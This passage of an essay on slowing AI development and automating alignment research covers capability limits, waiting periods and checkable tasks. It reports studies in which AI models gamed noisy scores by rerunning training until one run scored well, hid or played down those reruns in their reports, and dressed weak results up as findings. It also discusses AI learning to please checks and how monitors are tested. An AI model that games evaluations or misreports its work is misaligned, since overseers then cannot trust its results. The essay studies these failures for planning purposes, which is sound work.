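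This leaves out future generations, who would favour delay because they lose everything if people die out. It also assumes that a halt stops all the medical benefits, but MIRI's exemption for narrow AI would preserve some. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks the risk is small, but people who think it is large can share all of Amodei's hopes for medicine and still want to wait.

### Capability limits

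By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were asking for a slowdown, though not a halt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing the limit, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and Brockman did not say where to set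 the limit, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Like MIRI's moratorium, these limits would end when a condition is met. But they would be lifted in steps, and developers could keep building up to each limit, so they would lose less by waiting. Lifting the limits in steps requires a measure of capability that rival companies will accept.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed one the week before. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If it gives the correct tokens in a passage probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its loss is

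L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

and its perplexity is eᴸ. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

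*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining that allowed GPT-4o would therefore have allowed o3 too. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concerns that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

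Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss is also hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but it wouldn't remove the differences that come from training on different data.

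Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, especially for tracking one company's models over time. It would work reasonably well as a warning sign alongside tests of what finished models can do. If it were the only limit, it would be a proxy that several very rich companies had a strong incentive to get around.

Deciding what counts as a sufficient safeguard is harder, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment. They can test monitoring by planting misbehaviour in a model's work and counting how often the monitors catch it, so it is sensible to base the first limit on monitoring.

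### Waiting periods

Anthropic has begun to limit its own speed slightly. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. It is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models were so weak that studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. Amodei now expects that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

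The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop but offers only to drive slightly slower. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. If the chance of finding a solution is 5% per year, those 12 weeks raise the probability of finding one by about one percentage point.

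Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei says we need. Häggström is right about what Anthropic has promised, but the proposed law would cause a serious delay if the waits held up development. They might not, because companies could use older models or prepare other work in the meantime.

Anthropic's rule covers only capabilities research, so the company could use its new model for alignment research during the 14-day wait. The head start this gives alignment research may matter more than the delay itself.

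### Having AI do the research

Several AI companies hope to automate alignment research. The basic plan is to train an AI that is capable enough to do the research but still weak enough for people to check and control, then run many copies of it to work out how to align a somewhat more capable system. If people are satisfied with the result, that system does the next round.

Automating the search appeals to planners because nobody has to know the form of the solution beforehand. Research capacity could also grow far faster than universities can train researchers.

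But the same systems can do research on capabilities. Amodei writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. Suppose an alignment method needs six years of work at the current speed and dangerous systems are four years away, so researchers would finish two thirds of the work in time. If AI then doubles the speed of alignment research and triples the speed of capability research, the systems arrive in 16 months and researchers finish only 44%. If a halt or a limit kept capability research at its old speed, researchers would finish in three years, before the systems arrived. Buying time and automating alignment research therefore work better together than either does alone.

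The speedup also depends on which parts of the work AI can do. Suppose a project takes ten months, with six for writing code and running experiments, and four for choosing the question and judging the results. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would take four months, a speedup of 2.5 times. If people then needed another month to check the AI's claims, the speedup would be only 2 times. Two recent studies suggest that both the work left to people and the time spent checking matter.

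### Two tests of AI researchers

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something as good as a recent human idea they had never seen. The idea was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips, but no internet access. The models had to think of a new method, implement it and show that it did better than the existing one.

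Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Correcting for the slowdown lowers the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method made no improvement.

Both models reported inflated results. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report, while Sol omitted its own.

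Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not solve the problem even though they had apparently seen the answer, the SDPO paper, in training. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after some bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on questions with no score to maximise. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, more money for experiments, and internet access. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

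The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. The reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They asked other AI systems to review drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with time to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the papers weren't good enough by the agents' own standards.

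Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own methods. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

### Problems with checkable answers

It seems odd that AI failed to write an acceptable conference paper when it has solved famous problems that defeated mathematicians. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes a mathematical world in disarray.

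A common explanation is that AI does best where people or computers can check its answers. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, and a proof of it is right or wrong. Developers can also train models by rewarding correct answers, so models may well improve most on tasks that someone can score.

Alignment research provides some support for automating the search. Kirgis and colleagues list a project in which AI agents improved the training of a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and did better than people who had limited time. A program could score every attempt in that project. At Anthropic, AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, and they also worked with public tests.

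But Epoch's task had a score too, and the models still failed, probably because the score was slow and noisy. If identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the method's true performance. Sol and Fable 5 exploited this. By contrast, submitting a false proof ten times doesn't make it true. So besides being checkable in principle, an answer needs a check that takes little enough time and compute to repeat and is hard to pass by luck or by cheating.

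| Task | Is the question settled? | How people judge the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Exact check of a proof | Solved |
| Match SDPO | Yes | Slow, noisy score | At most 15% of the gain |
| Write a conference paper | Mostly | Opinion of experts | Two rejections |
| Align very capable systems | No | No agreed test | Unknown |

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Different models did these tasks, and people hear more about the problems AI solves than the ones it doesn't. A stronger model might also have done better on the conference papers. But some evidence suggests that newer models still struggle with less defined work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A better test would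 give one model the same research question twice, once with a reliable score and once without.

The gap probably won't last, either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) find that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

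### When the question is unsettled

If the explanation is roughly right, automation will help some parts of alignment research more than others. AI could soon do most of the work on faults that researchers can measure in current models. It could also help with theory by looking for counterexamples when someone proposes a definition of "honest" or a rule for debates. People can usually verify a counterexample even if they would never have found it, and they can then use it to improve the definition or rule.

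Choosing the question is harder to automate. Nobody can train an AI to recognise a solution from past solutions, because there aren't any. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents could not tell when they had answered a question adequately and did not abandon a bad approach for a fundamentally different one. These weaknesses would be especially harmful here.

More research may not help if nobody can tell which of it is sound. Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 proposals, of which 1% are sound. Suppose also that a check passes every sound proposal and 5% of the others.

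| What changes | Sound proposals that pass | Unsound proposals that pass | Share of passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| Ten times as many proposals | 100 | about 495 | 17% |
| The check passes 0.5% of unsound proposals | 10 | about 5 | 67% |
| AI learns to please the check, so 20% pass | 10 | 198 | 5% |

Producing ten times as many proposals doesn't change how likely developers are to rely on a bad one. Checking proposals better makes a large difference, but an AI that learns to write convincing proposals can easily undo that improvement. The AI wouldn't have to be hostile to its developers to do this. Sol and Fable 5 inflated their results on an ordinary research task.

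Supporters of automation fairly reply that human researchers are also bad at judging alignment proposals. An AI only has to be better than they are, and many independent AI reviewers might catch faults that a few people miss. In the conference-paper study, AI reviewers did find many of the real faults. But reviewers based on similar models may all miss the same faults, and a planner would need evidence that they don't before giving them the final decision.

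For now, it makes sense to let AI do the engineering and spend scarce human time on choosing questions and building checks. A funder could repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with unpublished alignment papers. Running the agent costs a few thousand dollars, but experts need days to review each paper. If the original authors began to accept the agent's papers on open-ended questions, the funder would have good reason to move much more money into automation.

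### Readiness

Sometimes a planner can't identify any action that is clearly good. *Call to Vigilance* (2021) is the last essay in a series by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. Karnofsky thought it was too unclear which actions would help and which would do harm, so he advised readers to take whatever actions look robustly good today, and otherwise to get into a better position to act when the time comes. For an individual, preparing might mean learning about AI, building useful skills or saving money.

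Preparing for a halt is valuable when warnings are short. Suppose the world gets between zero and five years of warning before a dangerous system arrives, with every length equally likely. If governments need three years to organise a halt, they will be in time in 40% of cases. If preparation cuts that to one year, they will be in time in 80%. Governments can prepare without agreeing today that they will ever call a halt, which is also MIRI's argument for building an off switch first.

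A research funder can prepare in similar ways by agreeing with companies now on access to their future models, keeping a few experts familiar with stalled approaches, and arranging for computing power that it can direct to alignment at short notice. If someone finds a lever, these arrangements would let people use it sooner, whatever it is.

Preparing can become an excuse for doing nothing, because people who always expect better information next year will never spend their savings. People who build skills in AI may also end up using them at companies that build more capable systems. There is also more to do now than when Karnofsky wrote. In 2026 a funder can pay for independent tests, better monitoring and research on when training generalises, all of which look useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. Funders should weigh holding money in reserve against paying for this work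 now, and should rehearse using any reserve, as RAND does with its crisis exercises.
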